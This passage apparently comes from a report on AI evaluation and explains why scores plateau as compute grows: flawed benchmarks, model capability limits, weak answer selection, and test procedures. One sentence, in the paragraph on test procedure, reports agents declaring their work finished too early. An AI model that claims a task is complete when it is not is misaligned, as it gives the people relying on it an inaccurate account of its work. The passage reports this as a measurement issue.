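*Infrathon* (2026) found more support for long runs in AI infrastructure work. With equal GPU time, one long run beat the best of two or four shorter runs in nine of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three of them. In 90% of 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half, though this counts even tiny improvements.

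### A ceiling of the benchmark, the model or the selection method?

The same flat line can have several causes, and only some of them limit what the model can do.

A benchmark reaches its ceiling when the remaining questions are faulty or too few. In 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct missed only one of 128 grade-school math problems, and the official answer to that problem was wrong. In a set of 122 programming problems, 35 had tests that rejected correct solutions. AISI had too few unsolved hacking tasks. Without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the length of task a model can handle. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) observes that beyond such a point, a benchmark mostly measures how quickly each method reaches the ceiling.

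A model has reached its own limit when even a perfect checker finds no correct answer among its attempts. The Pythia models, which had trained on little code, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. More tokens also did not make up for a weaker model in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.478 with 34.5 million.

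If a model generates a correct answer but submits a wrong one, the selection method is the limit. Readers can tell how often this happens only if the evaluator publishes pass@k, the share of problems where at least one of k attempts is correct, alongside the score for the submitted answers. Even at the high setting, o3 failed about 9% of ARC Prize's public puzzles, many of them easy for people. ARC Prize's results don't include pass@k, so they don't show whether any of o3's 1,024 attempts at each of those puzzles was correct.

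The test procedure can also create a plateau unrelated to ability, for example when agents declare their work finished too early. In *Gym-Anything*, a second agent that checked for missed steps raised the success rate from 11.5% to 14.0% under the same step limit. METR (2026) notes that evaluators often report the score at which a curve levels off, but there is no such score if the curve never levels off.

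AISI hopes to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs, but it still lists this as an open question. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows one reason it is difficult. On two benchmarks of long tasks, models with similar early scores later made quite different gains. When the researchers accounted for each model's other abilities, they could decide when to stop a run. In replays of past runs, stopping runs this way saved about a third of the time and lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.
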